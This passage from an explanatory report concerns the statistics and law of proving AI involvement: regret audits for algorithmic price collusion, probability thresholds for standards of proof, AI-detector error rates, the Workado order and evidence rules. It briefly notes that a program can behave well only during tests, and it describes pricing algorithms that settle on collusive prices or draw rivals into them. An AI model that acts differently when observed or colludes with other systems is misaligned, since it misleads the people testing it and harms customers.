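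The theorem appears to understate the number of rounds required by a factor of four. Substituting its T into the margin formula gives exactly r, so a seller whose regret is also r is exactly at the pass mark of 2r and could easily fail. The proof assumes a margin of r/2, which takes four times as many rounds. With fewer than a quarter of the theorem's T rounds, the margin alone exceeds 2r, so no seller can pass.

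| Possible prices | Lowest probability | Tolerated regret r | No seller can pass below | Theorem's figure | Figure the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |
| 5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4.2 million | 16.7 million | 67 million |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 1.4 billion | 5.6 billion | 22 billion |
| 5 | 10% | 0.003 | 1.2 billion | 4.6 billion | 19 billion |

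An online marketplace with a million visits a day would reach 67 million rounds in about ten weeks if it drew a separate price for each visit. It would take 127 years for a petrol station that drew a new price every minute.

The last row matters most for catching cartels. Charging 0.60 and 0.65 in the standard example produces a regret of only 0.006, so a regulator who tolerates 0.05 would pass both sellers. To fail them, the regulator has to set r at about 0.003. Hartline and colleagues simulated this market for a million rounds with 19 possible prices, using an algorithm that picked a price at random 1% of the time. At r = 0.003 and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 2.5 quadrillion rounds. After a million rounds, the error margin is about 150, although no seller in that market can earn more than 1 per round. The simulated sellers would all fail the full audit for lack of data,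 whether they colluded or not.

### Who should bear the cost of thin data

In the tests on essays, accounts and server logs, too little evidence favours the accused because the null hypothesis is not rejected. This audit instead starts by assuming that the seller's regret is high, and passes only sellers whose data refute this. The margin keeps a colluding seller's chance of passing low however short the record is, so a shortage of data harms only sellers with low regret, who may fail the audit.

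Hartline and colleagues argue that this is the seller's responsibility, because the seller chooses the algorithm and decides what to record. If sellers could pass with sparse records, colluding sellers would benefit from recording little. Sellers can also comply in principle, since published algorithms achieve low regret whatever their rivals do. Hartline and colleagues also note weaknesses in the alternatives. The source code of a neural network reveals little about how it will behave, and a program can behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered a milder shift in the burden of proof. If evidence of harm grew, firms found to have broken competition law could have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed.

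The most obvious objection is that small sellers can't produce enough data. A shop with 100 sales a day would need more than 1,800 years to collect 67 million rounds. The 2025 paper notes that its method suits online markets with very frequent sales, and lists a smaller data requirement as an open problem. Better mathematics might reduce the requirement considerably, because the margin is a worst-case bound and real estimates may be much more accurate. Until then, the bound is part of the pass rule, so real sellers can fail because it is conservative. Exempting small firms would solve the problem for the shop, but it would also exempt the pairs of petrol stations where the German study found the largest effect.

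Sellers can make their records more informative by trying prices at random, but this costs them money, which adds to their regret. In the 2024 analysis, giving each of k prices an extra chance π of being chosen can add as much as k × π to the regret, on a scale where the highest price is 1. For five prices at 10% each, that limit is 0.5, ten times the tolerated 0.05. Cutting the chance to 0.5% reduces the added regret to at most 0.025, but raises the theorem's requirement to 5.6 billion rounds, as in the third row of the table.

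A seller whose price never varies can't pass the audit. Suppose the first seller in the example always charges the competitive price of 0.50 and sells to about 40% of buyers. The auditor has no evidence about demand at 0.95 and must assume that 40% would still buy. The pessimistic regret is then at least about 0.18, whatever the seller's cost. More rounds at 0.50 would not change this, just as more Moltbook posts could not reveal owners' private instructions.

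Unknown costs can also let a colluding seller pass. In the simulation, the sellers' algorithms mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the illustrative pass mark of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003, because 0.60 is close to the best reply at that cost. The seller therefore passes if the regulator's range of costs includes 0.30, although this comparison leaves out the error margin. The 2025 paper recommends investigating which costs are reasonable for the industry. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays fixed, which is not true for petrol.

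A seller can therefore fail an audit for at least three reasons: collusion, too little data or poor pricing. Regret counts prices that are too low as well as too high, so a shop that deliberately charges less than it could might fail even though its customers benefit. Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. A regulator could at least report the estimate and the margin separately. If the margin alone exceeds 2r, the regulator can't infer anything about the seller's conduct from the result.

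### Is low regret the right sign of competition?

Regret compares a seller's price with the best reply to its rivals' current prices, and ignores how they would react to a change. A petrol station's owner may keep the price high because he knows the station opposite will match any cut within minutes. Undercutting looks profitable if the rival's price is held fixed, so the station has regret and fails the audit. Brown and MacKay would count some of this behaviour as competition, since each firm is pursuing its own interests. Hartline and colleagues deliberately class it as collusion. Customers pay the high price either way, so the disagreement is about what the law should forbid, and sales records can't resolve it.

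A regret audit is more informative when it covers every seller in a market rather than just one. If all of them have almost no calibrated regret, their prices must be close to a correlated equilibrium, a state in which no seller could gain by departing from its own pattern of prices. The 2025 paper discusses a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which a rival draws a low-regret seller into high prices. An audit of that seller alone would pass it and miss the rival, which has high regret and would fail.

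### Enforcement through data and documents

US cases have so far depended on agreements and shared information. High prices that rivals reach independently are legal under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, so a plaintiff needs evidence of an agreement. Chen and colleagues mention an early prosecution over a price-fixing scheme on Amazon, in which people used algorithms only to carry out the scheme.

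More recent cases concern companies that supply pricing software to many competitors. Fisher (2025) lists suits over rental housing (RealPage and Yardi), hotels (Cendyn and Caesars) and health insurance payments (MultiPlan). In each, the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave non-public data to one pricing company and accepted the prices it recommended. The competitors are the supplier's customers, so plaintiffs don't need to infer from prices that they use an algorithm. The disputes are over what data the customers supplied, how the software used them and how often customers followed its recommendations. Contracts, emails, source code and usage logs can show these things directly, while price data are more useful for estimating the harm.

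The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software lets landlords "share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents". The complaint quoted the companies' internal statements at length. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, so the department did not have to prove its case at trial. Under the proposed terms, the software may not use competitors' current non-public data to set rents, and RealPage may train its models on competitors' non-public data only if the data are at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor can check both conditions from RealPage's records, without estimating any landlord's regret.

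## What legal and disciplinary rules can require

RealPage's monitor can read the company's own records, but most people who have to decide whether AI was responsible for something have much less evidence. They also work under rules about how sure they must be before acting. These rules rarely contain numbers, but translating them into numbers shows how good a detector would have to be to meet them.

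### Standards of proof as probabilities

Civil courts usually decide on the "preponderance of the evidence", also called the balance of probabilities, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the view that these standards are probability thresholds, more than 50% for the civil standard and perhaps more than 95% for the criminal one. On this view, an intermediate American standard, "clear and convincing evidence", is about 75% to 80%. Courts have not adopted these figures, and some have held that reasonable doubt needs no definition.

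Weighing the harm of a false accusation against the harm of a miss gives similar thresholds for acting on a flag. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, for example, the probability that the accusation is correct must be at least 90%. An investigator who knows the base rate can convert any threshold into the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach.

| Base rate of AI cases | To reach 50% | To reach 90% | To reach 99% |
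|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 | 231 |

If the only evidence is a flag from a detector with 80% power, a likelihood ratio of 9 requires a false-positive rate of about 9%, which many detectors can achieve. A ratio of 891 requires a rate of about one in 1,100. By the rule of three, confirming that rate means testing the detector on about 3,300 human-written texts without a single false positive. For a ratio of 9,801, it means testing about 37,000.

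The table also implies that two students could submit identical essays, get identical scores and receive different verdicts because AI use is more common in one student's department. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 gives a 48% probability of AI authorship where the base rate is 1%, and 97% where it is 30%. A university could use one base rate for everyone, but some of its findings would then be less certain than its standard requires.

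### Objections to the numbers

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that formulas and decimal points would make jurors see their role as mechanical and forget its humanising side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that probability thresholds can vary with what is at stake, and that they help to explain what standards of proof do even if no juror calculates anything. It adds that a 90% threshold means at most 10% of convictions should be wrong, with the actual share depending on how strong the cases are, and warns against the common misreading that the threshold produces one false conviction for every nine false acquittals.

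As Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), a criminal prosecutor generally has to prove both the forbidden act and the state of mind that makes it a crime, but an attribution test addresses only the act. Suppose there is a 70% probability that AI wrote an essay and, independently, a 70% probability that the student knew using AI was forbidden. Each claim is more likely true than not, but the probability that both are true is only 49%.

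The deepest objection is to deciding against a person on statistics alone. If 1,000 people attend a concert, only 400 of them paid, and there is no record of who did, then each person is 60% likely to be a gatecrasher. That meets the civil standard, yet few people would make a randomly chosen member of the audience pay damages. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. Some conclude that a verdict requires knowledge or belief, not just a high probability. Krauss (2022) discusses these in *Statistical Evidence* as reasons that don't depend on accuracy. Others argue that a probability taken from group statistics is too unstable, because one fact about the individual could overturn it.

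Accusing an international applicant of using AI because 69% of international applicants submitted a flagged essay would be a decision of this kind. A detector's flag on her own essay is different because it depends on the text she submitted. If she had written the essay herself, it would probably not have been flagged, provided her own false-positive rate is low. A student whose natural prose sets off the detector would have been flagged either way, so for her the flag is no better than a statistic about other people. The objection therefore supports Garland's demand for evidence about the individual writer, or at least about similar writers.

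### What a rule can demand of a test

The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that regulators require measures of uncertainty, results by subgroup and tests of robustness for AI systems. For high-stakes uses, it also recommends requiring evidence of how a system performs on data that differ from its training data. Regulators applying these recommendations to a detector would require its false-positive rate with an upper confidence limit, both overall and for each relevant group of people, and its power on the models people currently use.

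In AI safety testing, showing that a model almost never produces dangerous output is the same statistical problem as showing that a detector almost never flags a human text. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between error rates of 1% and 0.5%. The first row of the table gives Kaur's figures, and the other rows apply the same formula to lower rates.

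| Error rate in question | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% confidence | To halve its odds against a rate half as high | To cut those odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 1,400 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 13,900 | about 46,000 |

One proven mistake doesn't necessarily count against a detector. By Kaur's formula, a single wrong flag among 520 human texts favours a false-positive rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce about five wrong flags on average. A regulator who withdrew approval after one mistake would be misreading the evidence, even if the mistake was serious for the person accused.

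Requiring results by subgroup multiplies the number of texts needed, from 299 to 2,990 for ten groups. If a vendor may advertise only the groups in which its detector passes, each test has to be stricter, because ten tests give the detector more chances to pass one by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* provides corrections for testing several claims at once. A rule that requires the detector to pass in all ten groups needs no correction, since a rate of 1% or more in any one group would make the detector fail at least 95% of the time.

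Requiring zero errors would also reject good detectors. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% in every group has only a 5% chance of classifying 2,990 texts without an error. A better rule would test 773 texts per group and allow up to three errors in each group. This rule gives the same protection against a bad detector, and the good one would pass about 92% of the time.

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent. They also report that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the safety claims based on them, and a similar rule for detectors could lead to the same problem.

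How much power to require depends on how much harm a miss would do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes at least 95% power at a 5% false-positive rate for studies of whether AI helps people to cause serious harm, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In student discipline, a false accusation is usually worse than a missed case, so a rule for accusations should fix the false-positive rate first. A minimum power still matters when someone relies on a negative result, such as a platform's report that it found no AI accounts.

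Showing that a detector has adequate power takes far fewer texts than showing that its false-positive rate is very low. If a detector flags at least 87 of 100 independent texts from a model, we can be 95% confident that its power on such texts is at least 80%. A rule could therefore require a test on a hundred fresh texts after every major model release, and a large test on human writing less often to check the false-positive rate.

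### The Workado order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has enforced a modest version of these demands. Workado claimed that its AI detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of text (Federal Register, 2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised the model as built on a wide range of material but had trained or tuned it to classify only academic text.

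The commissioners voted 3-0 to approve a final order, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and submit compliance reports one year after the order and annually for three more years.

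The order sets no minimum accuracy, and accuracy would be a poor standard to regulate by. If half the test texts were AI-written, 53% accuracy means that power was only six percentage points above the false-positive rate. A detector could have that accuracy while flagging nearly everything or almost nothing. Even the advertised 98% accuracy would not have justified many accusations. If both error rates were 2% and 1% of texts were AI-written, only a third of flags would be correct. The order also covers only one company's advertising claims, so it does not stop a school from misusing an honestly described detector.

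### Rule 707 and its alternatives

American courts can control weak tests more directly by refusing to hear the results. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply to someone who pasted a text into a detector and printed the score, and who may know nothing about how the detector works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to AI output presented without an expert.

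The latest draft, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), requires whoever offers the output to notify the other side in advance and to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This proof ordinarily comes from an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the tests resembled the case, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have examined the system.

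The note gives no figure for a "low" error rate. A judge would also decide only whether the method is more likely than not to be reliable. A detector could pass that test and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags, if AI texts are rare enough in the population concerned.

The proposal has stalled. Public comments were mixed, and most commentators found the original term "machine-generated" too broad. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the redraft for comment, and its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according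 to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rules instead. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same rule to AI output, with exceptions for trustworthy statements (abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). Furman's committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which isn't possible with a machine.

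The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that AI may have fabricated. A party calling an item a deepfake would first need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. If 10% of similar items are fabricated, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of fabrication to 50%, so the side offering the item would need further evidence of authenticity to get it admitted. The committee sees no urgency, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes.

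Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that Ontario's draft rules would let a court require anyone offering acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data and the inputs, and to support its reliability. If a court found that an item was undisclosed AI content, it would presume the item inadmissible. That presumption makes the finding decisive, so relying on a weak detector could lead to serious errors about which evidence is admitted.

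### Barring a score as the only evidence

Many universities worry more about how much to rely on a detector than about which one to trust. HEPI published a recommendation that a detector's score may justify a closer look but should never decide a case, and that any institution using a detector should publish its assumed false-positive rate. Vanderbilt University, which had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that a 1% false-positive rate implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers and switched the detector off.

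Vanderbilt's total is a good reason for caution, but it is a poor measure of how reliable each flag was. If 3% of the papers contained AI text and the detector had 80% power, it would have flagged about 1,800 papers with AI text and 730 without it, so 71% of its flags would have been correct. In a 2026 survey, 12% of UK students said they had put AI text directly into their work. If 12% of the papers contained such text, about 92% of the flags would have been correct.

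Both figures would justify a finding of misconduct under a pure "more likely than not" standard. Many universities apply that standard, so a rule against using a score as the only evidence is stricter than their standard of proof. The extra strictness is sensible because the published error rate is an average over students, and a university can usually get more evidence by talking to the student.

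A rule that requires more than one piece of evidence is easy to satisfy if it doesn't specify what kind. A second detector would count, and so would a lecturer's feeling that the prose sounds wrong, but both respond to the same wording as the first detector. A better rule would require evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, an interview or the discovery that a cited source doesn't exist.

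### Getting more evidence

Lawmakers can also ensure that better evidence exists before a dispute begins. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The amending law that gave providers more time for watermarks also postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and monitoring exams, but not ordinary chatbots, shopping agents or pricing software. Six months can also be too short. Newby's case took almost 15 months from essay to judgment, so logs kept for the minimum period would have been gone by then unless someone had asked for them early.

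The Act also imposes a broader duty of disclosure. Since August 2026, it has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, writes that the Commission's draft guidelines cover virtual assistants, automated telephone systems and AI agents, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An agent that only fills in forms on a shop's website probably falls outside this duty, because it doesn't deal directly with a person. The law could cover such agents by requiring signed identifiers, which some agents already send voluntarily.

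Disclosure and identifiers work well for operators who comply, but they make it harder to accuse those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are AI, reaching a 90% probability that a particular account is AI takes a likelihood ratio of 81. If 90 of the AI accounts then disclose, only 10 of the remaining 910 accounts are AI, and the required ratio rises to 810.

| Measure | What it can show | Main cost | Who can avoid it |
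|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Whether an account generated a text or command | Storage of private conversations | Anyone running an open model |
| Disclosure to users | That the other party is software | Checking and enforcement | Operators who ignore the duty |
| Signed agent identifiers | Whose agent made a request | Easier tracking and blocking of customers' agents | Agents that leave requests unsigned |
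| Records kept by the accused | How someone produced a text or price | Time and expense, especially for small sellers | Anyone who can fake the records |

Logs raise serious privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their health, work and legal disputes. A narrower duty would require the provider to say whether its model produced a particular passage, without handing over the conversation. Ontario's drafters faced a similar problem with prompts, which may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Their draft lets a party keep its prompts private, but the judge may then refuse the evidence.

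This compromise puts the burden on whoever holds the records, as the regret audit does with sellers. That is fair when the holder knew beforehand what to keep, could keep it easily, and is the only one who has it. An AI company usually meets all three conditions, but a first-year student who was never told to save drafts does not. The university chose the detector, so it should have to produce the error rates, which it can require from the vendor as a condition of purchase.

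### Matching the response to the evidence

The law requires less evidence for smaller intrusions. Ross notes that police in the United Kingdom can stop and search someone on reasonable grounds for suspicion, which would never be enough for a conviction. Universities and platforms could likewise require less evidence for milder responses. The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, and the likelihood ratios assume a base rate of 10%.

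| Response | Probability of AI | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person about it | 20% | 2.3 |
| Take a closer look, with a request for drafts or logs | 50% | 9 |
| Label the content as probably AI-made | 80% | 36 |
| Impose a penalty that stays on record | 95% | 171 |
| Expel the student or ban the business | 99% | 891 |

Labelling work as machine-written is more serious than examining it more closely, because other people can see the label. An author whose article is labelled can lose readers or work even if the platform later apologises. Questioning a student privately does little harm if the examiner is neutral, but it becomes a punishment if the same students are questioned every term. Universities could avoid that by also interviewing some students at random. Students chosen at random are not being accused, and their interviews show how honest students usually perform,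 which an examiner needs to know before treating a poor interview as evidence.

An institution's response can vary with the strength of the evidence, but it should not scale punishment to the probability of guilt. A university that halved the penalty whenever it was only half sure would regularly punish innocent students and would punish guilty ones too lightly. A low probability is a reason to investigate further or to take a step that is easy to reverse.

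### The case against strict thresholds

When the test is weak, most offenders go unpunished under a strict standard of proof. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and that a detector has 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. Scores for the human-written and AI-written essays follow bell curves of equal width. The university uses each essay's exact score to calculate the probability that AI wrote it, and penalises the student if that probability is high enough.

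| Probability required | AI essays penalised | AI essays missed | Human essays penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 640 | about 360 | about 150 |
| 90% | about 300 | about 700 | about 12 |
| 99% | about 70 | about 930 | fewer than 1 |

The 50% threshold produces the fewest total errors, about 510. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it should do so whatever the mix of cases. At the 99% threshold, a student who submits an AI essay has a 93% chance of escaping. Honest students then compete for grades and places with people who face almost no risk, and some may decide to use AI too. One can reasonably argue that a university is also unfair to honest students if it protects the accused however many guilty students escape.

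Repeated submissions weaken this argument somewhat. At the 90% threshold, a student who submits eight AI essays has about a 94% chance of at least one penalty, while an honest student who submits eight essays has about a 1% chance. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent from one essay to the next. In practice, the detector may miss all eight essays from a student with a good humanizer, or flag every essay from an honest student whose style happens to trigger it.

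With more evidence, a university can identify more AI essays without lowering its standard of proof. Suppose it interviews the roughly 550 students whose cases an interview could decide, and that 70% of AI users explain their essays badly, compared with 10% of honest students. Keeping the 90% threshold, it would penalise about 470 AI essays instead of 300, and about 14 human ones instead of 12. More than half of the AI essays would still go unpenalised, even after 550 interviews. A university that can't accept so many misses would do better to have students write more of their assessed work under supervision than to penalise them on weaker evidence.
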